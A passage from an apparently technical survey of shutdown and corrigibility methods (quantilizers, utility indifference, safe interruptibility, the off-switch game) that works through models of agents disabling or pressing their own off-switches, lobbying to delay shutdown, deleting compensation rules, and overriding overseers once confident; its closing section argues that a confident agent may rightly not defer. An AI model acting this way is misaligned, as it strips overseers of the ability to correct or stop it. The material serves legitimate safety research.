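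The agent learned only that the network had held, which the plan already allowed for. But the plan was based on this branch's worst 2 points in 92, or about 2.2 per cent, and the agent now judges the branch by its worst 10 per cent, which makes it less cautious than its plan. In a branch that makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, recalculating makes an agent more cautious instead. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) describes this inconsistency as the main difficulty in controlling CVaR. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes the mishandling of risk as a less well-known cause of time inconsistency than hyperbolic discounting.

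Two versions of CVaR avoid the problem, according to *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021). *Precommitted* CVaR always evaluates risk from the starting state, so the agent in the example goes ahead with the inspection. *Nested* CVaR applies the same risk level at every stage and uses the later evaluations to calculate the earlier ones. If an agent using it skips the inspection, it assigns a loss of 5 to the branch in which the network holds, and therefore a loss of (8 × 60 + 2 × 5)/10, or 49, to the whole job. This is lower than the 50 for inspecting, so the agent plans from the start to skip. Its choices are consistent, but its average loss over the worst tenth of episodes is actually 52.6. A designer who wants the inspection therefore needs to require more than time consistency.

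### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a way to limit harm that the designer can't describe in advance. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions people usually take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth.

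Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, which is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

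Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. That is a factor of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, the figures in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work from the research institute that employed Taylor.

An agent that takes many actions in an episode could sample in more than one way. Carey treats a whole policy as a single action. The agent then samples once, and the factor for the entire episode is 1/q. If it samples a new action at each of T steps, the factor applies every time. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses. The responses have the same probabilities whoever is acting, and each action is at most 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. So, for every complete history h,

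P(h | quantilizer) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ · P(h | trusted distribution)

and the bound on expected cost is (1/q)ᵀ times the trusted cost. With q = 0.1 and T = 5, sampling once gives a factor of 10 and sampling at every step gives a factor of 100,000.

An agent can reach the larger figure. Suppose harm requires five particular actions in a row, each with the highest expected utility at its step and a probability of one in ten under the trusted distribution. The trusted distribution produces the whole sequence once in 100,000 episodes. An agent that samples once from the top tenth of whole policies produces it at most once in 10,000 episodes, but an agent that samples from the top tenth of actions at each step produces it in every episode.

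Re-planning pushes an agent from the smaller bound towards the larger one, because each new draw from the top tenth multiplies the bound by another 10. MIRI reports that Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor stays at 1/q if each action's cost is separate from the others and no action changes later situations. Otherwise, a designer can divide the allowed factor between the steps. For example, sampling from the top 63 per cent at each of five steps keeps the total factor at about 10, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.1, but it makes the agent much less selective at each step.

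The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling several outputs from a model trained on human behaviour and returning the best one. If an agent drafts ten whole plans this way and carries out the best, no plan is more than ten times as likely as it was under the model. If it instead drafts ten candidates for its next action at each of five steps, that limit rises to 100,000 times. The post expresses doubt that the method makes generative models much more useful, since a smaller q makes the agent both more capable and more dangerous.

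Even a single draw over whole policies gives protection only on average. If the draw selects a harmful policy, an agent that keeps to its plan will carry it out. Carey also shows that quantilizers have no performance guarantee when the hidden part of the reward is unbounded in both directions, since large hidden benefits can then cancel out large hidden costs in the trusted distribution's average. In Carey's experiments on three control tasks, quantilizers outperformed agents that maximised the flawed reward, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation of people on only one task.

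### Carrying the unspent budget

An agent can avoid renewing its cap by tracking how much is left. In Haviv's example, region 1 uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the permitted 0.125. That leaves 0.025 for a branch with probability 0.5, so the limit at y should be 0.05. Chong and colleagues prove that the original policy is optimal at y under this adjusted limit. If the designer includes the adjusted limit in the state, an agent that re-plans at y will choose a again. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* describes fixes for CVaR that also enlarge the state. In the inspection example, the agent would carry forward the 2.2 per cent.

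One drawback of carrying the budget, as with Machina's agent, is that the present situation alone doesn't determine the right limit, so an agent that restarts without the stored figure may go back to the full cap. Rare histories can also receive very generous limits. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to be broke no more than 30 per cent of the time, on average. Someone who doesn't win the lottery can keep the figure to 20 per cent. The unused 10 points pass to the branch in which they do win, where they are divided by the small chance of winning. If that chance is 1 in 100, the limit after a win is more than 1,000 per cent, and the optimal policy is to squander the prize. Carrying the budget therefore preserves the cap as judged from the start, but it doesn't stop an agent from saving all its violations for a rare event.

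In Wang and Gros's method, whenever the agent re-plans, it calculates how likely its old plan is to stay safe from the current state onwards. The new plan's probability of staying safe must be at least γ times that figure, where the designer sets γ just below 1. The agent doesn't have to calculate what would have happened in other branches. After n re-plannings, the probability of a safe mission is at least γⁿ times that of the first plan. If the first plan is 97 per cent safe and the designer needs 95 per cent after ten re-plannings, each new plan may be about 0.2 per cent less likely to stay safe than the one it replaces. The agent always has a permitted plan, because it can keep the old one. But it has to remember the old plan to make the comparison, and if the old plan is unlikely to stay safe, the new one may be too. For the disk agent, once the disk is full, the old plan has no chance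 of staying safe, so any new plan is acceptable.

### Imposing the limit at every history

A designer who wants a step-level guarantee can require the limit to hold at every history the agent reaches. Haviv favoured *sample-path constraints*, which must hold along every course of events instead of on average. A policy then meets the limit at the start if and only if it meets it at every state it can reach, and the lottery winner may no longer squander the prize. However, no policy satisfies such a constraint in Haviv's example, because the coin toss sends half of all episodes to region 1, where the share of bad states is 20 per cent whatever the agent does.

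Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In the example, the 12.5 per cent limit would apply to regions 2 and 3 but not to region 1. Action b is then acceptable both from the start and at y, so re-planning changes nothing. However, the expected share of bad states is now 15 per cent, which would break a promise of 12.5 per cent overall. This may still be the better arrangement for a shutdown button, because the designer can forbid the agent to disable the button at any history and deal separately with the chance of a hardware fault.

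Limiting the risk at each step separately can require very strict limits in long episodes. Wang and Gros calculate that guaranteeing a 95 per cent chance of a safe 100-step mission requires each step to be safe with probability 99.95 per cent. This assumes the worst case, in which no two violations occur in the same mission. If a system that leaves its safe region usually stays outside for a while, much looser limits would give the same overall safety, and the strict ones make the system needlessly slow or overcautious. The per-step probabilities are also calculated from the start of the episode, so they still allow a rare history in which a violation is certain.

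### Controllers that re-plan at every step

Re-planning is routine in *model predictive control*, a method for controlling physical systems such as vehicles. At each step the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers therefore try to prove *recursive feasibility*. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) uses the term to mean that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step.

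The usual proof constructs a fallback plan. *Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (2022) takes the previous plan, removes the action just carried out and adds a new one at the end. The added action is safe only if every plan ends in a *terminal set*, a group of states in which some simple rule keeps the system inside the set and within its limits. *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (2022) makes this an explicit assumption. For an AI agent, the terminal set might contain the states in which it has saved its work and can stop without damage. Every new plan would have to end in one of these states, and if the planner found nothing better, the agent could finish the old plan and stop.

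The proof is harder when disturbances have no maximum size, because one violent gust may leave a vehicle where no plan meets the limits. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) solves this by applying the limits to a nominal path, which the disturbances don't affect. The controller uses measurements of the actual state only to choose among the plans that meet those limits. A permitted plan therefore always exists, and the limits on the probability of a violation, calculated from the initial state, hold for the real system even when it re-plans. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) also handles unbounded disturbances, by placing conditions on the mean and spread of the state at the end of each plan.

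A system can re-plan at every step and still keep a policy-level guarantee. But under indirect feedback, measurements don't tighten the limits. If the wind has pushed a vehicle close to an obstacle, the controller may continue with a plan that is now quite likely to hit it, because such episodes, judged from the start, were rare enough to satisfy the guarantee.

Most of these proofs also assume a linear system and disturbances that engineers can describe statistically, and these assumptions are unlikely to hold for an agent that works among people. The terminal set may also be hard to find. For example, an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may have nowhere safe to stop. The designer would then have to forbid the move unless the agent could complete or reverse it from every intermediate point.

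## Paying the agent to be indifferent to its shutdown button

A cap on harm limits how often the agent may interfere but leaves its reasons for interfering in place. A designer can also try to remove those reasons. The archive agent disables the button because a shutdown would cost it a sorted archive, worth 100, so the designer could write its utility function to award the same 100 whenever someone presses the button. Armstrong (2010) introduced this idea in *Utility indifference* with a scenario where a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would have reason to take control of the explosives or the person, but an indifferent one would not.

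Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out the payment for an episode with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The agent maximises a combination of the two:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

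U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected from continuing to work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. A fixed amount would have to be exactly right. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if the amount is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. If the amount is too high and the agent can't reach its own button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

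The agent's second action doesn't affect f, so after a press the agent does whatever U_S rates highest, which is to shut down. Before the press, the value of shutting down cancels out. The pressed case is worth E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which equals E[U_N | no press; a₁], the value of the unpressed case. Since both cases are worth the same, the probability of a press doesn't matter:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

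The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

### Bad news and neglected switches

Two serious flaws follow from that equation. To show one, Soares and colleagues add a coin toss to what the agent observes, with U_N worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, the toss is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent then receives a payment of 10, because the payment equals the average U_N when the button isn't pressed.

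Soares and colleagues call this an incentive to "manage the news". The agent would also remove a mechanism that pressed the button after heads, and if its programmers tended to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change them. The paper compares this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of performing it would be, and suggests that counterfactual reasoning might avoid the problem.

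The other flaw is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds shut down. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery and can save a little effort, worth 0.01 under U_N, by leaving out the code that stops the machines after a press. Under U_S, machines that keep running after a press are worth −1,000. But leaving out the code also raises f by 1,000 to offset that loss, plus 0.01 for the saved effort. The agent gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves out the code. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the damage to the shutdown. A guarantee about the original button therefore doesn't extend to machines that the agent builds later in the episode.

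### A worked example: work that turns out to be worth 16 or 4

In the 2015 model, the agent learns nothing between its first action and the button press. Suppose it makes an observation in between. At the start, work with the button unpressed is worth 10 on average and shutdown is worth 0, so the designer sets the payment at 10. The agent then learns whether the work is worth 16 or 4, which were equally likely. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can disable the button or press it itself. Either action lowers its payoff by 1.

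| Payment fixed at 10 | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is worth 16 | 14.2 | 15 | 9 |
| Work is worth 4 | 5.8 | 3 | 9 |

At the start, a shutdown and an uninterrupted job are both worth 10 to the agent. After the good news, a shutdown would leave the agent 6 worse off, so it disables the button. After the bad news, a shutdown would leave it 6 better off, so it presses the button itself.

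As in the archive, the best policy at the start already included the interference. That policy is worth 12, while leaving the button alone throughout is worth 10. Checking that the pressed and unpressed cases are equal at the start doesn't show what the agent will do once they aren't.

Soares and colleagues recognised the difficulty. They note that an agent that starts out indifferent gains a reason to prevent its shutdown if it then wins a lottery, and that in longer episodes the correction would have to cover every partial history. In the example, this means recomputing the payment when the button is pressed, so that it is 16 after the good news and 4 after the bad. Leaving the button alone is then worth 16 or 4, and either kind of interference is worth 1 less, so the agent leaves the button alone in both cases.

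The recomputed payment is still a fixed rule, because the same history always earns the same payment, so re-planning gives the agent no reason to change course. The agent also gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed before or after the news, since 16 and 4 average 10. But the payment has to reflect everything the agent knows. If it were based on an hour-old progress report, an agent that had since discovered the work was worth 16 would again lose 6 if the button were pressed. Recomputing also makes the coin-toss arm pointless, because the payment after tails is 0.

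### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) applies this repair to multi-step episodes and tests it in a simulated car factory. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button, after which every new petrol car counts as −2. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press in every simulation where lobbying had any effect.

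Holtman first tried a fixed correction, which was to raise the value of electric cars after the press. At a value of 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby. A designer would have to find that figure before starting the agent. Holtman's main design instead makes the agent calculate the payment itself when someone presses the button:

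f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world, including a full record of the past. V_N(x) is the value of continuing from x under the old rewards, and V_S(x) is the value under the new ones. After the press, the agent earns V_S(x) from its work, and the payment brings the total to V_N(x). With this rule, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones. It never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

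The proof uses the same cancellation repeatedly. In any state where someone has just pressed the button, the agent's total is V_N(x), which is what an agent that kept the old rewards would get from there. Substituting this into the calculation for every earlier state shows that, before the press, the agent acts exactly like one with only the old rewards. After the press, it acts exactly like one with only the new rewards. Holtman proves this for every state, so the guarantee is step-level and doesn't depend on the agent keeping to an earlier plan. The agent breaks ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, preferring those that leave its reward function untouched.

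However, an agent that acts as if it had the old rewards may still touch the button. In one set of simulations, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered car production in that step by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1 per cent. The coin-toss arm has a similar loophole. When Holtman simulated a gamble that came with a free arm, an agent using a version of the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent considered only the odds, so it accepted the gamble, along with the arm, when the odds were favourable.

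Holtman therefore recommends making interference difficult. For example, the agent could keep its old rewards only as long as it receives signed messages from a control centre, so that people "press the button" by stopping the messages. The agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key to disable this button.

Like the 2015 agent, Holtman's agent neglects whatever it will need only after a press. In one simulation, it could give up one car at step 3 to stop a process that would otherwise end electric production at step 10. It didn't, and from step 10 on it built nothing. Holtman fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 that applies before the press whenever V_S(x) falls below a minimum. The agent can't escape the penalty by getting the button pressed, because Holtman counts the penalty among the old rewards, so V_N(x) includes it and therefore the payment does too.

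The drawback of this indifference is that the agent can't prepare for a button press it knows is coming. In step 6, Holtman's agent interrupts production to improve a petrol line, even though it will never use the line because people press the button at the end of that step.

### What the proof assumes

Holtman's proof assumes that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function unchanged. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its compensation rule. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and afterwards it lobbies for delay again. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the visitor has to offer 5,006 cars. A much larger penalty would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, and would let an attacker extort cars with a barely credible threat to change the function. So if an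 agent learns mid-episode of a good enough offer, it may plan to delete the rule that the guarantee depends on.

The proof also assumes that the world's response doesn't depend on which reward function the agent contains. This is close to the swap argument's condition that the world respond only to the agent's actions. Holtman found that when this assumption fails, the agent commits *virtual self-sabotage*, as he calls it. To calculate V_S(x), the agent models a successor that contains only the new rewards, whereas the real agent contains the combined function. The agent can therefore build a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects the new rewards on their own. The device goes off only in the calculation, where it lowers V_S(x) and so raises the payment. In Holtman's simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press to collect the payment.

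A forum entry also called *utility indifference* had warned of this kind of problem in an earlier version of the payment, advising "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Holtman keeps the minus sign but has the imagined successor contain the same function as the real agent, so that no device can tell the two apart. With this change, the proof no longer needs the assumption.

A harder objection is that V_N(x) starts from a world where the button has already been pressed. The payment makes up for the change in the agent's rewards but not for the press's other effects. Suppose the agent can build one of two automatic production lines, each making ten cars a step. One makes petrol cars whatever happens, and the other monitors the button and switches to electric cars after a press. If ten steps remain when the button is pressed, the first line adds 200 to V_N(x) and the second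 adds only 100, ignoring discounting. An agent without the extra penalty prefers the line that ignores the button. The penalty would prevent this, because the unstoppable petrol line makes V_S(x) strongly negative, but it wouldn't prevent an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, which the new rewards don't count. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all the formal requirements and still lobby "for other reasons".

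The agent in the proof also has a perfect model of the world and sees all of it. Holtman argues that the result extends to agents that are still learning, if their model is internally consistent at each moment. But the payment to such an agent depends on its estimates, including whether anyone has pressed the button. A sensor may register a press when an engineer pushes the button or when a rock falls on it, so an agent can be indifferent to the sensor's reading without being indifferent to what the engineer wants.

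### Why not make the agent prefer correction?

Since a 1 per cent gain is enough to change an indifferent agent's choice, a designer might want an agent that strictly prefers to be corrected. Expected utility theory makes this hard. Suppose an episode can end in outcome A, B or C, and the agent's utility depends only on which. People want to correct the agent by giving it a new policy that leads to A. If it lets them, it gets u(A). If it disables the correction, it can choose any of the three outcomes, so it gets the largest of u(A), u(B) and u(C). That can't be less than u(A), so the agent never strictly prefers to be corrected. It is indifferent only if A is one of its favourite outcomes. To be indifferent whichever outcome people steer it towards, it would have to value all three equally, and then it would have no reason to pursue any of them.

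The designer can let utility also depend on whether a correction took place, and rate every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one. An agent with this ranking won't block a correction. But if people don't plan to correct it, the same ranking gives it a reason to trick them into doing so. The designer wants the agent to prefer corrected outcomes only when people intend to correct it, but an expected-utility maximiser has a single ranking of outcomes, which doesn't change with what people intend. An agent that looks safe on Monday, when it expects a correction on Friday, may therefore become manipulative on Wednesday, when it learns that its programmers are satisfied and have cancelled the correction.

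*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that should not spend resources on getting the button pressed or on keeping it unpressed, but should still spend them on other things. Such an agent must either be indifferent about the button or lack a preference altogether. A later section examines the second possibility.

The one exception to this argument is when utility depends on the complete history and not just on how it ends. The designer can then penalise disabling and tricking directly while keeping the agent's preferences coherent, but has to define those acts. Soares and colleagues object that an agent penalised for deception would still search for ways to influence its programmers that the definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

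### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Many agents have no model of the world and learn by trial and error. Such an agent may come to avoid its button because interruptions have reduced its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Whenever it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

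Their solution is to make an interruption temporarily replace the agent's policy, so that the learning algorithm treats the forced actions as the agent's own choices. A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, these interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as well as it could if it were never interrupted again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

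Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard algorithms that keep a running estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

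Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

When an interruption forces a bad action in the next state s′, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action there, but Sarsa uses the value of the forced one. Sarsa therefore learns lower values for states where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that this can change what the agent does. In one state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or move to a second state and earn 1. There it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur in the second state at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to move. The designer repairs Sarsa by changing the target to use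 an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The guarantee applies to the learning rule and holds only in the limit. Interruptions may at first have to fail some of the time so that the agent can still explore, with the chance that one takes effect rising towards 1. At any given time, the agent may still avoid its button because of what it has learned so far. The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover an agent that can permanently break its button. Orseau and Armstrong drop that assumption for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. But their definition compares an agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, so an irreversible mistake early on doesn't count against it.

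*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversary who can put the agent in danger, and shows that the designer must then trade off the agent's chance of following the optimal policy in the limit against its chance of escaping. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Their method also doesn't handle scheduled interruptions. If someone switches a robot off at two o'clock every morning, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that has learned to act as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

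## Deference that depends on the agent's uncertainty

An agent that is indifferent to being switched off can still interfere with its off-switch for a small gain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving the agent a positive reason to keep the switch working. The agent aims to do what is best for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want, so the switch is useful to the agent.

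In the game, the agent has one action in mind, whose value to the person is U. The person knows U and the agent doesn't. The agent can carry out the action without asking, which bypasses the switch and is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the agent off. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). The agent compares averages, and

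E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A software assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and assigns equal probability to every value between −40 and 60 that the hotel could have for her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

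The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the link between the person's decision and U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if switch-offs were random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and stopping.

### A person who is wrong one time in twenty

People do make mistakes, and some make many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. To see how errors affect deference, suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the person gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time in both cases. If the agent believes with probability p that the action is good, its options are worth

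Deferring: 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5

Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

| Belief that the action is good | Deferring | Acting | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.8 | −0.4 |

If the agent's probability that the action is good is above 0.95, it does better by acting without permission. The threshold equals the person's accuracy because asking makes a difference only if the answer is no. An agent that starts at 0.99 and hears a refusal still gives the action an 84 per cent chance of being good, so it would treat the refusal as a mistake.

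Higher stakes raise the threshold but don't remove it. If a bad action lost 1,000 units of value instead of 10, the agent would defer up to a belief of about 0.9995. The threshold falls when asking also uses up value. If each question used up 1 unit, deference would end at 0.85.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

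Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The second term remains as long as the person might overrule a correct guess. The remaining loss may be tiny if people rarely err on important questions, but an agent that maximises expected utility will still avoid it.

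### A certificate for too small a problem

An agent with a belief of 0.6 that its action is good passes an inspection based on the table, since deferring is worth 5.5, acting 2 and stopping 0. Suppose it can run a test before deciding, which good actions pass 99 per cent of the time and bad ones 1.5 per cent of the time. The action passes in 60 per cent of episodes, and the agent's belief then rises to 0.99. After a failure its belief falls to 0.015, and its best option is to stop.

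At the start, a plan to ask the person regardless of the test result is still worth 5.5. A plan to act without permission after a pass and stop after a failure is worth 0.6 × 9.8, or 5.88. The best plan at the start therefore already includes overriding the person whenever the agent becomes confident.

Like the archive agent, this one is dynamically consistent, so when it re-plans after the test, its original plan is still best. The certificate fails because it covered only a problem with one decision and nothing left to learn. A designer could make the gym agent behave as planned by making it resolute, but that wouldn't help here because this agent's original plan already includes the override.

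The agent may disable its switch before it has the test result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the person is the only source of information about U. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide. Suppose the person has to decide today and the test result arrives tomorrow. If the agent leaves the switch alone and runs the test only if the person lets it continue, the episode is worth about 5.64. If it disables the switch today and relies on the test, the episode is worth 5.88. So an agent whose belief is only 0.6, far below the threshold, disables its switch on the first move to stop the person from ending the episode before the better evidence arrives, unless disabling it lowers the episode's value by more than 0.24.

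In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes the value an agent expects from being corrected as a "wasting asset", because it falls as the agent becomes more competent. Clark also notes that an agent could accept corrections early, while they are useful, and take control of its overseers later. An engineer who watched only the early part of such an episode would see good behaviour.

Several later papers extend the game without settling what happens as the agent learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves the dynamic version for future work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has many states and treats the original game as a one-shot special case, but its agent asks for oversight because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the person wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defines corrigibility at every round of a multi-step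 game, an approach discussed in a later section.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may override a person simply because each has information the other lacks, even when the person is perfectly rational, shares the agent's goal and can answer at no cost.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and the agent has code for the job. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

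| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell which type of code it has. Their best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (5 − 1)/4, or 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows the code is modern when the agent asks, and still allows it only on version 2.0. This arrangement is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that it is the only optimal one.

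"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the agent knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The model has only one round, but the result suggests that an agent's reason to defer may weaken over a longer episode. At the start, the person may have read the same files as the agent. After the agent has worked alone for a day, the person probably no longer knows everything it knows, so the agent may no longer have that reason to defer, even if it is no more confident than before.

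If the agent could report which type of code it has found, the person could make every decision correctly, and always asking would be worth 2. But giving the person only some of the missing information, or letting the agent say only a little more, can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent asks about both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but asks about one type and runs the other without permission when the person sees the full number. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which allowing the agent one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. Full reporting avoids this, although the theorem guarantees only that *some* optimal arrangement has the agent always defer. If the person has also told the agent everything, an arrangement in which it never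 asks is equally good, and the designer needs a rule to break the tie.

Reporting can also reduce the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relates deference to the agent's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the person's. If the agent shows the person the test result and the person's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the threshold above which the agent acts without asking rises from 0.95 to 0.995. An agent with a belief of 0.99 then goes back to asking. Deference lasts only if the person's reliability keeps pace with the agent's confidence.

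### Agents that would rather not ask, or not obey

The original theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes a decision worse, on average, for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditioning. Neth argues that real agents may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities, or that thinks it could update wrongly, may also refuse evidence. Neth expects advanced agents to think they could update wrongly, because exact conditioning is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

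Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. Suppose the assistant now thinks that the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking is worth 40.5. If it misleads with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The channel might be noisy, or Alice might be lying or deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making the assistant more confident.

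This agent still satisfies Good's theorem, because deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. An agent that defers does what she says, so it can't book after a refusal. With an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, while asking and then choosing freely is worth 40. If it were free to choose, the agent would book even after a refusal. It would think it 84 per cent likely that Alice dislikes the hotel, but it expects her to lose only 5 if she dislikes it and to gain 45 if she likes it. An engineer who sees an agent ask for permission therefore can't conclude that it will accept a refusal.

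### Whether a confident agent ought to defer

A defender of the off-switch game can reply that the agent is right not to defer in these cases. In the example with the test, an agent that always asks carries out a bad action in 2 per cent of episodes, because the person wrongly approves it. The agent that trusts the test carries out a bad action in only 0.6 per cent of episodes, and it also forgoes fewer good actions. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, requiring it to defer makes the person worse off by their own standards.

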